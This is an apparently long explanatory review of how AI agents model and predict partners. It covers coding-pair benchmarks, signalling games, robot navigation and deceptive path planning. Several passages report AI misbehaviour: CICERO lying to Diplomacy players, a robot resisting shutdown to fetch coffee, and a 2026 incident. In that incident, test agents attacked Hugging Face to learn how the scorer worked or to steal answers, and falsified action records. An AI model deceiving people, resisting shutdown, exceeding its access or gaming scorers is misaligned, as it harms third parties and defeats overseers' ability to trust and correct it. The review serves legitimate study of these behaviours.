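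The researchers wrote a joint solution for every group of features, so every pair of features is compatible. But in 77 per cent of the tasks, the separate reference solutions for the two features conflict. The table compares a pair of agents with one agent that has to add both features.

| Model | One agent | Two agents | Share of successes kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 (48%) | 183 (28%) | 58% |
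| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 (47%) | 168 (26%) | 55% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 (36%) | 91 (14%) | 39% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 141 (22%) | 87 (13%) | 62% |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 41 (6%) | 30 (5%) | 73% |

Khatua and colleagues report that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25 per cent of coding tasks when working in pairs, roughly half the rate of a single agent. Models that coded better alone did not reliably keep more of their ability in pairs. MiniMax-M2, for example, was the third-best coder alone but lost the most.

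Messages made almost no difference to success. Pairs of GPT-5 agents succeeded in 27.9 per cent of tasks with or without them. Messages did help agents avoid conflicting edits. An ordinary merge worked for 20 per cent of GPT-5's tasks with messages and 14 per cent without. Agents often agreed on who would edit which lines without agreeing on what the code should do. In one case, two agents divided the lines correctly but still failed because they never discussed which parameter values to use.

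The researchers read 50 failures by hand to find out why pairs failed. In 42 per cent, one agent had clearly said what it was doing and the other carried on as though it were not. For example, one agent said where it would insert a set of global filters, and its partner then wrote code as if those filters would not exist. In another 32 per cent, agents did not do what they had promised. In the remaining 26 per cent, agents communicated poorly, such as by not replying to a direct question.

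In failures with the most common cause, the agent did not have to infer its partner's goal. The partner had stated its intention plainly, and the agent still did not use it. Khatua and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that training may be partly responsible, since developers teach models to be wary of claims they cannot check, and neither agent could look at the other's copy. The percentages are rough, partly because deciding why a pair failed takes judgment. With only 50 cases, the true share for the most common cause could also easily be anywhere from 30 to 55 per cent.

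Larger teams did worse on a subset of 46 tasks, where success fell from 68.6 per cent with two agents to 46.5 with three and 30.0 with four. Success should fall somewhat if each extra agent adds another feature that has to work. If each agent's part succeeded independently, a rate of 68.6 per cent for two agents would imply about 57 per cent for three and 47 for four. The actual scores fell faster, so adding agents seems to have made each one's part harder. But the subset is small, and its tasks were much easier than the benchmark as a whole, where pairs of agents succeeded less than 30 per cent of the time whichever model they used.

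### A newer coding model

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are no longer among the strongest coding models. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tests Claude Opus 4.8 on a different set of paired requests. In complementary pairs, the two pieces of code have to fit together, which they don't if, for example, one agent writes a function that returns a list and the other writes code that expects a dictionary. In contradictory pairs, both requests change the same code in ways that clash, although a careful programmer could satisfy both.

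| Arrangement | Contradictory | Complementary |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% |
| Two at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two at once, aware of each other | 26% | 60% |
| Two at once, with free messaging | 20% | 63% |
| Two at once, with messages at set checkpoints | 22% | 71% |
| Two at once, with messages and each other's request | 56% | 83% |

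The fall from 62 to 16 per cent on contradictory pairs is weak evidence about how well the agents model a partner, because neither agent knew it had one. The researchers had also chosen pairs whose separate reference solutions failed when merged, so agents working alone were likely to clash.

In the lower rows, agents that knew about each other and could send messages succeeded on only 20 to 22 per cent of contradictory pairs, or 32 per cent with the best messaging system. When the researchers gave each agent the other's request word for word, success rose to 56 per cent. Most of the shortfall therefore disappeared once each agent knew its partner's goal, which the partner could have sent in a message. However, the researchers also told these agents to solve both problems together, so each could try to do the whole job without predicting its partner.

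Six combinations of open-weight models and coding tools showed the same pattern on contradictory pairs. They averaged 60 per cent with one agent, 19 per cent with two agents unaware of each other, 24 per cent when the two could message freely, and 48 per cent when each was given the other's request. The percentages for Claude Opus 4.8 imply that it was tested on only 50 contradictory pairs, so the difference between its 20 and 26 per cent is three pairs.

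Some agents agreed on a correct joint design and still failed. In some runs, each agent left the merging to the other, and in others, the agents avoided the code where their changes would conflict. An agent that leaves a job to its partner needs to check that the partner has not left the same job to it.

When agents worked one after the other, the researchers sometimes showed the second agent a record of the first one's edits. Agents overwrote their predecessor's work in 30 per cent of handovers with the record and 15 per cent without it, although the record might be expected to help them work out what the first agent had wanted. The transcripts suggest that the second agent often took the edits for failed attempts at its own request. Its list of possible goals included only its own task, so it didn't recognise the edits as good work towards a different one.

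### Observing a partner and predicting it

An agent that coordinates well may be anticipating its partner or just reacting to what it sees. In *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations using 1,000 simulated household tasks, such as moving plates to the kitchen. A robot and a simulated human, each controlled by its own copy of a language model, worked together but could not talk to each other. The four models tested were Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V3.2 and two versions of Llama 3.1.

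The researchers switched three features on and off in every combination. With observation, agents in the same room could see each other's actions, such as picking up an apple. With sharing, agents in the same room pooled what they knew about where objects were. With prediction, an agent had to name its partner's next action before choosing its own.

Observation reduced wasted effort for all four models. Sharing knowledge cut the number of simulation steps by up to 25 per cent but hardly changed how often the agents succeeded. For the weakest model, sharing without observation was the worst arrangement. The shared knowledge did not include who had moved what, so an agent might find that a cup had moved without explanation. Szlatincsán and colleagues think the difficulty is in inferring that the partner caused the unexplained change.

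Prediction lowered the success rate in 15 of 16 comparisons, which covered the four models under each combination of the other two features. Including four more comparisons in which the agents could see everything, it lowered the rate in 19 of 20. These comparisons share models and tasks, so they are not independent, but the direction of the effect is very consistent.

To measure how good the predictions were, the researchers had to separate anticipating an action from recognising one already under way. An action such as walking to the table takes many simulation steps, and the two agents choose their actions at different times, so the simulated human is often in the middle of an action when the robot makes a prediction. Suppose she is carrying a plate to the table and will then put it down. If the robot predicts that she will walk to the table, it has only recognised her current action.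 This prediction is correct under a lenient score, which accepts either her current action or her next one, but wrong under a strict score, which accepts only the next one, putting down the plate.

Part of the agents' apparent accuracy came from recognising what their partners were already doing. Observation and sharing also improved their predictions of the type of action, such as walking or placing, much more than their predictions of the object or place involved. Even when they could see everything, the Llama models got the type of their partner's next action wrong more than half the time.

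Poor predictions could do harm in this set-up because each one stayed in the agent's prompt and could influence its later choices. But turning prediction on also added a description of the partner's possible actions to the prompt, so some of the effect may have come from the extra text. Prediction also made the agents mention their partner in 55 to 100 per cent of cases, yet they succeeded less often. How often a model's reasoning mentions its partner is therefore a poor measure of how well it is cooperating.

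#### Training the predictions

The models in the household study received no training on their predictions. In *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant to predict how a user would reply to it. The assistant drafts an answer, predicts the user's reply and revises the draft until it predicts that the user will be satisfied. During training, it learns from the user's actual reply to the draft it shows. A simulated user also generates the reply it would have given to each discarded draft.

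In a test where an assistant and a user solve maths problems together, training the assistant to predict the user, and having it draft and revise its work, raised accuracy to 79.6 per cent, compared with 74.1 for ordinary reinforcement learning. The drafting and revising may account for some of that gain. But removing only the training on predictions lowered scores in every comparison across maths, coding and writing. So predicting a partner can help if the agent learns from its wrong predictions.

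Predicting a reply to one's own draft is easier than predicting where someone in another room will go next, which may also help. The user in all these tests was another language model, so the assistant learned to anticipate that model's replies, which may be more regular than a person's.

### Signals nobody has agreed on

Even when agents share a goal, a perfectly clear signal may mean something else to the partner if they have no convention. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* with a small game called Cat and Dog. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to name the animal. Both get the same reward, which is 10 if he is right and −10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal without penalty by turning a light on or leaving it off, or she can take a penalty of 5 to remove a wall so that Bob can see the animal. Either player can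 also quit, for a reward of 1 if Alice quits and 0.5 if Bob does.

If *p* is the probability that Bob reads the light as Alice intended, a signal followed by a guess is worth

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

If the light has no agreed meaning, the chance *p* that Bob reads it as Alice intends is one half, and signalling is worth 0 on average. If Bob realises this and quits, they get 0.5. Removing the wall guarantees 10 − 5 = 5, so Alice should signal only if she is more than 75 per cent sure that Bob will read the light her way. Two players who had agreed on a code beforehand would get 10 every time, which may be why signalling is tempting.

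Hayler and colleagues prompted each model 100 times from the same position. Grok, Ministral and Qwen3-Max-Thinking, playing Alice, consistently turned on the light whichever animal they saw, so Bob could not learn anything from it even if he knew Alice's habit. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about three-quarters of the time. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, played the best strategy for partners who are strangers, removing the wall as Alice and quitting as Bob when they saw only the light.

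Gemini 3 Pro always turned on the light for a cat, so it did well with a copy of itself and badly with other models. In one game with GPT-5.2 as Bob, Gemini wrote in its reasoning that there was no inherent reason to prefer either code, but it used the light anyway because the chance of 10 looked better than a guaranteed 5. GPT-5.2 took the light's natural meaning to be a dog and guessed wrong, without considering quitting.

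Stronger models have not steadily become better at modeling their partners. More reasoning made Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5 mini coordinate worse, because they more often imagined a shared convention. It made the newer Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove the wall more often. But GPT-5.6 Sol removes it far less often than the older GPT-5.2.

The researchers also told models that their partner was an identical copy. Signalling could then be a good choice, as long as the model always used the same code. GPT-5.2 cut its use of the wall from about 75 per cent to about 5 per cent, but instead of using a code, it almost always turned on the light. It behaved as though a copy would understand its signal, but a light that is almost always on conveys little information.

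Changing the wording changed the models' choices even though the payoffs stayed the same. When the signals became a red light and a blue light, the GPT models removed the wall more often, while Qwen3-14B quit more often as Alice. Hayler and colleagues acknowledge that the game cannot distinguish poor reasoning about the partner from a failure to notice that no convention exists. The effect of wording suggests a third possibility, that the models were partly responding to familiar phrases without working out the game.

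#### Shared written principles

Agents that cannot agree on a signal can still agree on how to choose one, or when to avoid signals altogether. Hayler and colleagues propose giving all agents the same written statement of general principles for coordination, which they call a coordination-friendly definition. Because the principles are general, they do not tell Alice and Bob what the light means in Cat and Dog. Models given such a definition consistently chose to remove the wall in that game and scored 5. The definitions also improved coordination in a range of other games, and some produced by automatic search worked better than ones people wrote.

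Requiring every agent to have received the same text stretches the idea of a partner never met before. Hayler and colleagues argue that zero-shot coordination permits agreement on a method as long as it is not specific to the game. Independent companies could in principle publish such a text and give it to all their agents.

Someone who has never seen the text would still benefit from some of it. If Alice removes the wall, any Bob who can see the animal will recognize it. But an agent that learned to distrust every signal it had not agreed on would also ignore signals that people share, such as a nod.

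### What the tests may hide

Low scores on these tests may reflect how researchers set up the agents as well as the models' own ability. The clearest evidence is in *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which used a single model to compare set-ups on 47 of the CooperBench pairs. One agent alone succeeded on 26, two agents in the standard set-up did worse, and two agents in the researchers' own framework, also called Relic, succeeded on 28. The framework turns lessons from earlier problems into rules that software enforces, such as reviewing every change to a shared interface before merging it.

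The standard set-up had therefore understated what a pair could achieve with that model. But if someone must review every interface change, an agent need not predict whether its partner will break the interface. The framework may have reduced the need to model a partner without making the agents better at it. The same may be true of letting agents work one after the other, which brought Claude Opus 4.8 much closer to the single-agent score.

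Du and colleagues also left 183 of the 652 CooperBench pairs out of their full evaluation because they considered them broken. If no agent could pass those pairs, the original scores were all too low. But scores for one agent working alone and for two agents working together would be too low by the same proportion, so the ratio between them would not change.

The prompt may also partly explain why CooperBench agents discussed where to edit more successfully than what to write. It told them to prevent merge conflicts and to share exact file paths and line numbers, but it did not tell them to agree on what their functions should return. Khatua and colleagues found that better prompts brought only marginal gains, but most of their revisions were aimed at merge conflicts.

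Cost limits some of the results as well. Hayler and colleagues tested agents that choose each move from a text description in all nine of their games, but they used only two models for this because more would have been too expensive. In *EnactToM*, three of the seven models had incomplete runs, and the researchers counted every missing attempt as a failure. Messages also add to the cost because providers charge by the token, a unit of text. In Mediratta and colleagues' study, two agents with messaging cost about 1.4 to 2.2 times as much as a single agent. A tight budget does not seem to explain the CooperBench results, though, because giving agents more than 100 actions did not help.

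### From AI partners to people

None of these experiments had a human partner, though several of the experiments with trained *Overcooked* agents did. A language model played the human in the household study and the user in the study by Zeng and colleagues. Khatua and colleagues suppose that working with people and working with other agents depend on the same basic abilities, but they tested only pairs of agents.

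The failures most likely to carry over to human partners are those that do not depend on who the partner is. An agent that goes 15 turns without sharing an important fact, or promises a change and never makes it, could do the same with a person. It is less certain that an agent that ignores another agent's stated plan would also ignore a person's. Developers train assistants mainly to follow people's requests, so an agent may pay more attention to a message from its user than to the same words from another program.

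Failures caused by mismatched conventions are harder to generalise to human partners. The right choice in Cat and Dog depends on how often the partner reads the light as Alice intends. Signalling to a person would be the better choice if more than three-quarters of people took a light to mean a cat, but nobody can work out that proportion from games between models. The benefit of observation in the household study also depended on the simulator giving each agent exact information about what the other was doing. A real robot would have to recognise a person's actions from camera images, and would sometimes get them wrong.

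Success rates with agent partners do not carry over to human partners, because people behave differently when something goes wrong. A person holding a picture frame would probably ask which cabinet it belongs in, and ask again if she got no answer. She might succeed with an agent that fails with other agents. A test that counted only finished tasks would give the agent credit for her question, and would not show that the agent had not told her where the frame belonged.

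## When the other agent may conceal its goals

Inverse planning assumes that an agent acts as it would if nobody were watching. This assumption fails when the agent gains from being misread. On the A/B grid, an agent bound for A can take two steps up and then two steps left. This is one of the shortest routes, so the agent takes no extra steps, but halfway along it the observer still gives A a probability of only 50 per cent. An agent with nothing to hide might take the same route, so the observer cannot tell from the route alone whether the agent is concealing its goal.

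An agent may conceal its goals without being hostile. A driver moving cash between banks, for example, has good reason to hide the next stop from thieves. The observer faces the same problem whether or not the agent is hostile, because the agent chooses its actions partly to influence what the observer believes.

### Hiding the goal and suggesting a false one

Masters and Sardina (*Deceptive Path-Planning*, 2017) distinguish two ways to mislead an observer. An agent can dissimulate, hiding its real goal by keeping several goals plausible, or simulate, making a false goal look more likely than the real one. They count a step as deceptive if it leaves some other goal at least as probable as the real one. The table shows three routes to A with β = 1. The first two are the ones compared earlier for legibility.

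| Route to A | Steps | Probability of A after each step |
|---|---|---|
| Left, left, up, up | 4 | 88, 98, 99, 99% |
| Up, up, left, left | 4 | 50, 50, 88, 98% |
| Right, up, up, left, left, left | 6 | 12, 12, 12, 50, 88, 98% |

The third route takes two extra steps, and the observer believes for half the journey that the agent wants B. But it doesn't conceal the real goal any closer to A than the second route does. On both routes, the observer is last undecided at the square (0, 2), two steps from A. Masters and Sardina call this the last deceptive point. After it, A stays the most probable goal until the agent arrives.

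They also show how close to its goal an agent can get before the truth must show. Their observer uses the path-planning shortcut described earlier, comparing only how much nearer the agent has come to each goal. Somewhere on the shortest path between A and B, the agent has gained equally on both. If that point is a distance *r* from A, then

r = (d(A, B) + d(start, A) − d(start, B)) / 2

where d is the shortest distance between two places. On the grid this is (4 + 4 − 4) / 2 = 2. Anywhere closer than two steps, A is the most probable goal whatever route the agent took. A guard at A who needs more than one step's notice therefore cannot count on getting it from the agent's movements. With several false goals, the smallest *r* applies.

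The starting point also matters. If the agent starts one square further left, *r* falls to 1, and after two steps up the agent is next to A while the observer is still undecided.

To see how much deception lengthens a route, Masters and Sardina generated routes for 50 problems, each with three false goals, on video-game maps. They then checked whether each route was deceptive at various points before it came within *r* of the real goal.

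| Route | Average cost | Deceptive halfway to *r* | Deceptive just before *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 215.9 | 40% | 12% |
| By way of a false goal | 375.2 | 100% | 100% |
| By way of the balance point | 245.2 | 76% | 74% |
| The same, avoiding every revealing square | 248.7 | 100% | 100% |

An agent that avoided every revealing square travelled 15 per cent further than the shortest path, while one that visited a false goal first travelled 74 per cent further. The detour would also be less convincing to a person, who would see the agent reach the false goal and keep going. The program does not account for this because it ignores the route in between.

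In the first row, 40 per cent of ordinary shortest paths were deceptive by this definition halfway to the radius, although the planner that produced them was not designed to conceal the goal. An observer who treated every unclear route as a sign of concealment would therefore wrongly suspect many agents that were not hiding their goals.

Later planners mostly use the same two strategies, which *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026) describes as ambiguity and exaggeration.

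### What suspicion adds and what it costs

A recogniser that assumes the other agent is sincere is easy to exploit because that agent can run the same calculation. According to *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021), deceptive planning commonly inverts intention recognition. The agent works out what the observer would conclude from each action, then picks an action that would mislead the observer.

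The observer can respond by adding deceivers to its list of hypotheses. Suppose deceivers always feint on the first step, so one going to A steps right and one going to B steps left. If the observer sees a step left and is certain that the agent is sincere, it gives A a probability of 88 per cent, as before. If it thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the agent is a deceiver, the probability of A falls to 73 per cent. At a 29 per cent chance, the step is no evidence for either goal. At 50 per cent, the observer gives A only 31 per cent, so it favours B.

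But a deceiver who knows this can change its habits. Once observers read a step left as a sign of B, an agent bound for A can deceive them by walking left. This is the same regress of nested beliefs, except that the two sides now have opposing aims. Masters and Sardina cite João Hespanha's conclusion that an observer who does not know what to believe must decide as if it had observed nothing. So a suspicious observer can avoid being misled but often still cannot infer the agent's real goal.

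Suspicion also has drawbacks when the other agent is sincere. The observer who allowed for a 10 per cent chance of deceit lost 15 points of justified confidence, and a household robot that treated its owner this way would have to ask far more questions. A suspicious observer also has twice as many hypotheses to evaluate, since each goal has a sincere and a deceptive version.

Gurney (2026), in *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence*, asks when reasoning about an opponent's mind is worthwhile. In his model, an agent has no reason to do so unless the two hold different information. The more complex the conflict, the more such thinking is likely to help. Gurney cites negotiation experiments by de Weerd and colleagues, in which reasoning about what the other side thinks you think helped in unpredictable settings and did harm in simple ones. He also notes that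 people tend to estimate an opponent's sophistication from their own, so a clever observer may mistake a simple error for a double bluff. The model is theoretical, and Gurney leaves its testing to future simulations and experiments with people.

An observer who meets the same deceiver repeatedly can do better by learning its habits. After enough trips on which the agent stepped right and ended up at A, a step right becomes evidence for A. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies this case in grid worlds. The observer is a neural network trained first on honest routes. On each trip, it predicts the goal from the first part of the route, and it is updated afterwards using the true goal. In the experiments, planners designed for a fixed observer soon stopped deceiving this one.

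A deceiver that revises its route after every trip does somewhat better, but its revisions always lag one trip behind the observer. Cao and colleagues add a slower adjustment that, after several trips, changes the policy from which the agent starts adapting, based on how the observer has been learning. They report that this sustained the deception without making the routes much longer. However, the agent in these tests sees the probability the observer gave to each goal, and the driver of a cash van would not have this information about a thief watching the van.

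### CICERO and the game of Diplomacy

In a negotiation, agents can mislead with words as well as movements. The board game Diplomacy is a useful test because players need both cooperation and betrayal. Seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. They talk privately, then write down their moves in secret and reveal them at the same time. Players need allies to succeed early on, but only one can finish first, and promises are not binding.

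In 2022, Meta introduced CICERO, a program that played Diplomacy with people by exchanging ordinary written messages. It had to judge how far to trust what the other players told it. It started from a model of what people usually did in similar positions after similar conversations, then shifted its prediction towards moves that would benefit the player:

P(move) ∝ H(move) · exp(value of the move / λ)

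H(move) is the probability that a typical person would make the move, and λ sets how closely the prediction follows typical human behaviour. Suppose a player has promised not to attack, and people keep such promises 80 per cent of the time. If attacking is worth 2 points more to the player than keeping the promise, and λ is 1, the predicted probability of an attack rises from 20 to 65 per cent. The promise is still evidence of what the player will do, but it is weaker evidence when the player would gain by breaking it.

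Before writing to another player, CICERO planned its own moves and selected the moves it would encourage the other player to make, and its language model wrote a message to fit them. Meta's researchers entered it in 40 games in an anonymous online league, where it scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10 per cent of players who had played more than once.

This design was supposed to keep CICERO honest, but a message that fits the plan when CICERO sends it can become false when the plan changes. Whether CICERO also deceived people deliberately is disputed. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of deceptive behaviour by AI systems, argues that it did. In one game, CICERO played France and conspired with Germany to trick England. Once England believed CICERO was protecting the North Sea, CICERO told Germany they were ready to attack. In another case, it attacked Russia after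 agreeing not to. After a fault kept it offline for ten minutes, it told another player it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

These cases differ in how strongly they suggest an intention to deceive. The plot with Germany is the clearest evidence, because it shows that CICERO already planned to attack England while reassuring it. The attack on Russia could have followed a change of mind. The claim about a girlfriend was plainly false, but the language model may only have been producing what people say after an absence. The survey also attributes CICERO's overwhelming first place partly to deception, but showing this would require comparing CICERO with an otherwise identical program that kept its promises.

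The method in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) can separate a lie from a change of mind by comparing the orders a player planned before a conversation, the moves mentioned in the player's messages, and the orders the player finally gave. If a player promises a move that was in neither set of orders, the promise was probably false from the start. If the move was in the first set but not the second, the player may have reconsidered. The same records show persuasion, when a player's orders change to match what somebody else asked for.

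The study found that CICERO consistently outplayed people across about two dozen games but was limited by its difficulty with deception and persuasion. It seems to have won mainly through good strategy. This is compatible with the lies reported in *AI Deception*, since a few clear examples do not show that CICERO lies often or well.

### Testing an intention by fixing the outcome

Diplomacy players write down their orders, which makes it relatively easy to compare what they say with what they plan. People rarely have such a record of what an AI agent was trying to do. On Dennett's view, they may ascribe whatever intention best predicts the agent's behaviour. This is unsatisfying when two intentions predict the same behaviour and one is much more worrying than the other.

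*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test that can separate intended outcomes from foreseen side effects. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have no reason to act as it did were that outcome guaranteed anyway. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would not start the fire if he were certain to get the money without it, but he would still start it if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway. So he intended to get the money but not to destroy the car, even though he knew the fire would destroy it.

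Sometimes no single outcome is enough to motivate an action. Alice gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to reduce her tax, and would keep her money if she got only one of these benefits from giving. The test then has to guarantee several outcomes together. Ward and colleagues require the smallest set of outcomes that changes the decision when guaranteed, which excludes side effects such as the charity's newsletter.

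The same test also identifies intermediate goals. A robot sent to fetch coffee may resist being switched off, because it cannot fetch coffee when it is off. If it were guaranteed to stay on, it would stop resisting, so it intends to stay on as a means of getting the coffee.

An observer can apply the test without knowing the agent's reward function by changing the situation and watching what the agent does. Ward and colleagues illustrate this with earlier experiments on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. One agent was trained with the coin always at the far right and learned to run right, which fit the goal of getting the coin and the goal of reaching the end equally well. When researchers put the coin in front of it, the agent carried on to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not its reason for running there. An agent trained with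 coins in many places did change its route.

They also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. They gave it the hidden goal of making a user say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already mentioned a banana, but not if the user had mentioned an apple.

Another of their examples gave a misleading result. A user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When the user added that he already knew how to make the explosive, GPT-4 refused. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach him. More likely, the extra sentence made the danger more obvious by naming the explosive in English. The sentence was meant only to establish that the user already had the knowledge, but it also gave the model new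 information. A control prompt that named the explosive without saying what the user knew would help to separate the two effects.

The test also applies to deception. On the A/B grid, the outcome to fix is the observer's ignorance. If the agent steps right on its way to A while someone is watching, but goes straight there when nobody can see it, it took the detour to mislead the observer. The test works less well when the agent can conceal its goal without a detour. An agent that takes two steps up has no reason to change its route when nobody is looking, because that route is as short as any other. Ward and colleagues prove that their behavioural test agrees with the agent's actual reasons if the agent chooses optimally in every altered situation and departs from its default behaviour only for a definite gain, but they say it is unclear how far language models meet the first condition. An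 agent that suspects a test may also behave as though it were being watched, in which case the test has not removed its reason to conceal its goal.

### METR's reading of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to exploit security flaws, and some of the tasks it had set them were impossible. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It concludes that the agents seemed to mainly want information about how the test's automated scorer worked, and to be less interested in stealing the answers. Either motive could have led them to search Hugging Face's data.

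METR's evidence came largely from the agents' written reasoning. Its investigators had AI agents read the records of 100 attackers who joined during the busiest hour and label each one's motives, with more than one allowed. The AI readers labelled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of other attempts, so at least 86 had both labels. When they had to name a primary motive, they chose understanding or reaching the scorer for about 60 per cent of the attackers and solutions or records for about 30 per cent. Many attackers were already confident that their own task was impossible. This fits METR's reading, because an impossible task would have no legitimate answer to steal.

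With 100 attackers, a gap of 60 to 30 is too large to be chance, but it could still come from labelling errors. METR says it had no time to inspect the labels in detail and that the two motives were often hard to tell apart. For example, an agent looking through another's attempts might have wanted a solution or clues about the scorer. The readers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents involved. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and could not rule out that the model had misled the investigators on purpose.

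At least 96 of the attackers' roughly 1,300 records also contained actions that the agents had falsified, although the cases METR found were small tests of the technique. The agents expected the scorer to check their actions, but they showed little interest in disguising their reasoning. Their reasoning is therefore better evidence of motive than the reasoning of an agent that expected someone to read it.

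One way to test the cause would have been to give similar agents a full description of the scorer and check whether they still attacked. A second test would have been to give them the answers instead. Most of the attackers seem to have wanted both, so a third test would have needed to supply both, as with Alice's donation. METR could not run any of these tests on the model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

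## Acting safely while the intention is uncertain

A car approaching a pedestrian at the kerb has to act before her intention is certain. She will probably stay there, but a car that always acts on the most likely guess will eventually hit someone. Suppose a collision is 10,000 times as bad as the short delay of yielding. If the delay counts as 1 unit of harm and *p* is the chance that she steps out, driving on has an expected harm of 10,000*p*, so the car should yield whenever *p* is above 1 in 10,000. Even if *p* is only 0.1 per cent, the expected harm of driving on is ten times that of yielding.

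This threshold assumes that yielding removes the danger and that the car would certainly hit her if she stepped out. If the car could still brake in time nine times out of ten, the threshold would rise to 1 in 1,000. Either way, the decision depends on the probability of a rare event. To be 95 per cent confident that people in some situation step out less than once in 10,000 times, an engineer would have to watch about 30,000 of them and see none step out. The engineer would also learn little about a child chasing a ball at dusk by watching adults at midday.

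A model of behaviour can supply a probability without so much observation, but that probability depends heavily on the model. Suppose the woman on the A/B grid is known to want A, and the danger is that she steps right. In the noisily rational model, the probability that she does is about 1 in 6,000 if β is 4 and 1 in 44,000 if β is 5. A car with a threshold of 1 in 10,000 would yield if β is 4 and drive on if β is 5. Ordinary behaviour hardly helps to determine which value is right, because a thousand steps with none to the right would raise the odds of β = 5 over β = 4 by only about 16 per cent.

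### Robots that freeze

A robot can also be too cautious to move. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the freezing robot problem, in which a robot in a busy enough place judges every way forward unsafe. Suppose a robot accepts a path only if its chance of touching anyone is below 1 per cent, and each person near the path has an independent 0.2 per cent chance of stepping into it. The robot would accept the path with five people nearby but reject it with six.

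The problem gets worse the further ahead the robot forecasts, because its uncertainty about each person's position grows with every step. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) explains that the overcautious forecasts for nearby people together rule out every movement the robot could make.

Trautman (2013) argues in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* that even perfect forecasts of each person's movements would not be enough for a robot to move well through a crowd. If several people are walking towards the robot shoulder to shoulder, there is no gap between their paths, so the robot goes all the way round them, even though they would have let it through. In one cafeteria run, a robot hit a wall while trying to keep out of people's way.

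People get through crowds because they make room for each other. Trautman's method, called interacting Gaussian processes, includes this cooperation in a robot's forecast of how people will move. It gives each person and the robot a probability distribution over smooth paths, based partly on recorded walks and likely destinations. It then lowers the probability of combinations in which two paths come too close. The robot chooses its path from the combinations that remain likely. It can therefore head for a gap that does not exist yet if people will probably open one as it approaches.

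Trautman tested this in 488 runs during busy periods in a dining hall at the California Institute of Technology. At densities near one person per square metre, the version that allowed for several possible destinations performed about as well as a person steering the robot by remote control. A planner that did not expect cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often, because it chose sudden, evasive routes, which can be more dangerous than continuing through a gap. However, the robot used overhead cameras, and a robot relying on its own sensors would sometimes lose sight of people.

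A robot that relies on people stepping aside may collide with someone who doesn't, such as a diner looking at her phone. A car that did the same could kill her. *Frozone* (2020) therefore aims to reduce freezing in moderately dense crowds without assuming that people will cooperate. In *L2B* (2020), the robot addresses the people around it to clear a path, which at least gives them a reason to notice it.

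Even a correct model of how people give way may become inaccurate. Hoffman and colleagues point out that people adapt to a robot's behaviour, so any inference about them quickly goes out of date. If pedestrians learn that a certain make of car always stops for them, more of them will step out in front of it, so the car's caution will have raised the probability that its model was estimating.

### Widening the forecast when the model fails

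A robot can be more cautious with someone who is not behaving as expected than with someone who is. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) developed a method for doing this with a small drone that crosses a room while a person walks through it. They use the noisily rational model, but treat its β as a measure of how well the model explains the person's current movement, rather than how rational she is. For example, if she walks round a spill that the drone cannot see, the drone's estimate of β will be low even though she is behaving sensibly.

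The drone begins with a probability for each of about ten values of β. Whenever the person moves, it uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of the values that made the move likely. Between moves, it evens out the probabilities slightly, so that older evidence counts for less. It then forecasts where she might be at each later moment under each β, and averages the forecasts, weighted by the current probabilities. A high β gives a narrow forecast along the direct route to her destination, while a low β spreads the forecast in all directions. The drone rejects any path with more than a 1 per cent chance of a collision at any moment, so a wider forecast makes it keep more distance.

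Confidence falls much faster than it builds. Suppose the woman on the grid wants A, and the observer assigns 90 per cent probability to β = 5 and 10 per cent to β = 0.1. If she steps left, as expected, the probability of β = 5 rises only to 93 per cent. If she steps right instead, it falls below 0.1 per cent, and the predicted chance that her next step is also to the right rises from about 3 to 29 per cent. This method would also have helped the observer who stayed 99 per cent sure that a woman wanted A while she walked to an unlisted door. That observer would still not have identified the door, but would have lost confidence at her third step.

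Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them around a simulated drone. They compared their method with versions that fixed β at 0.05 or 10.

| What people did | Distance kept with an adjustable β | Drone's travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Walked straight to a known place | About the same as with a fixed β | About the same |
| Walked round a spill unknown to the drone | Usually greater | Shorter |
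| Walked to two known places and an unknown one | About the same | Several seconds shorter |

The version with β fixed at 0.05 always treated its forecasts as uncertain, yet it came closer to the people walking round the spill than the adjustable version did. Constant caution was therefore not the safest policy in this test. The test replayed recorded walks, so nobody could react to the drone, and the method itself assumes that people do not react. The method also handles only one person at a time, so the results do not show what happens in a crowd.

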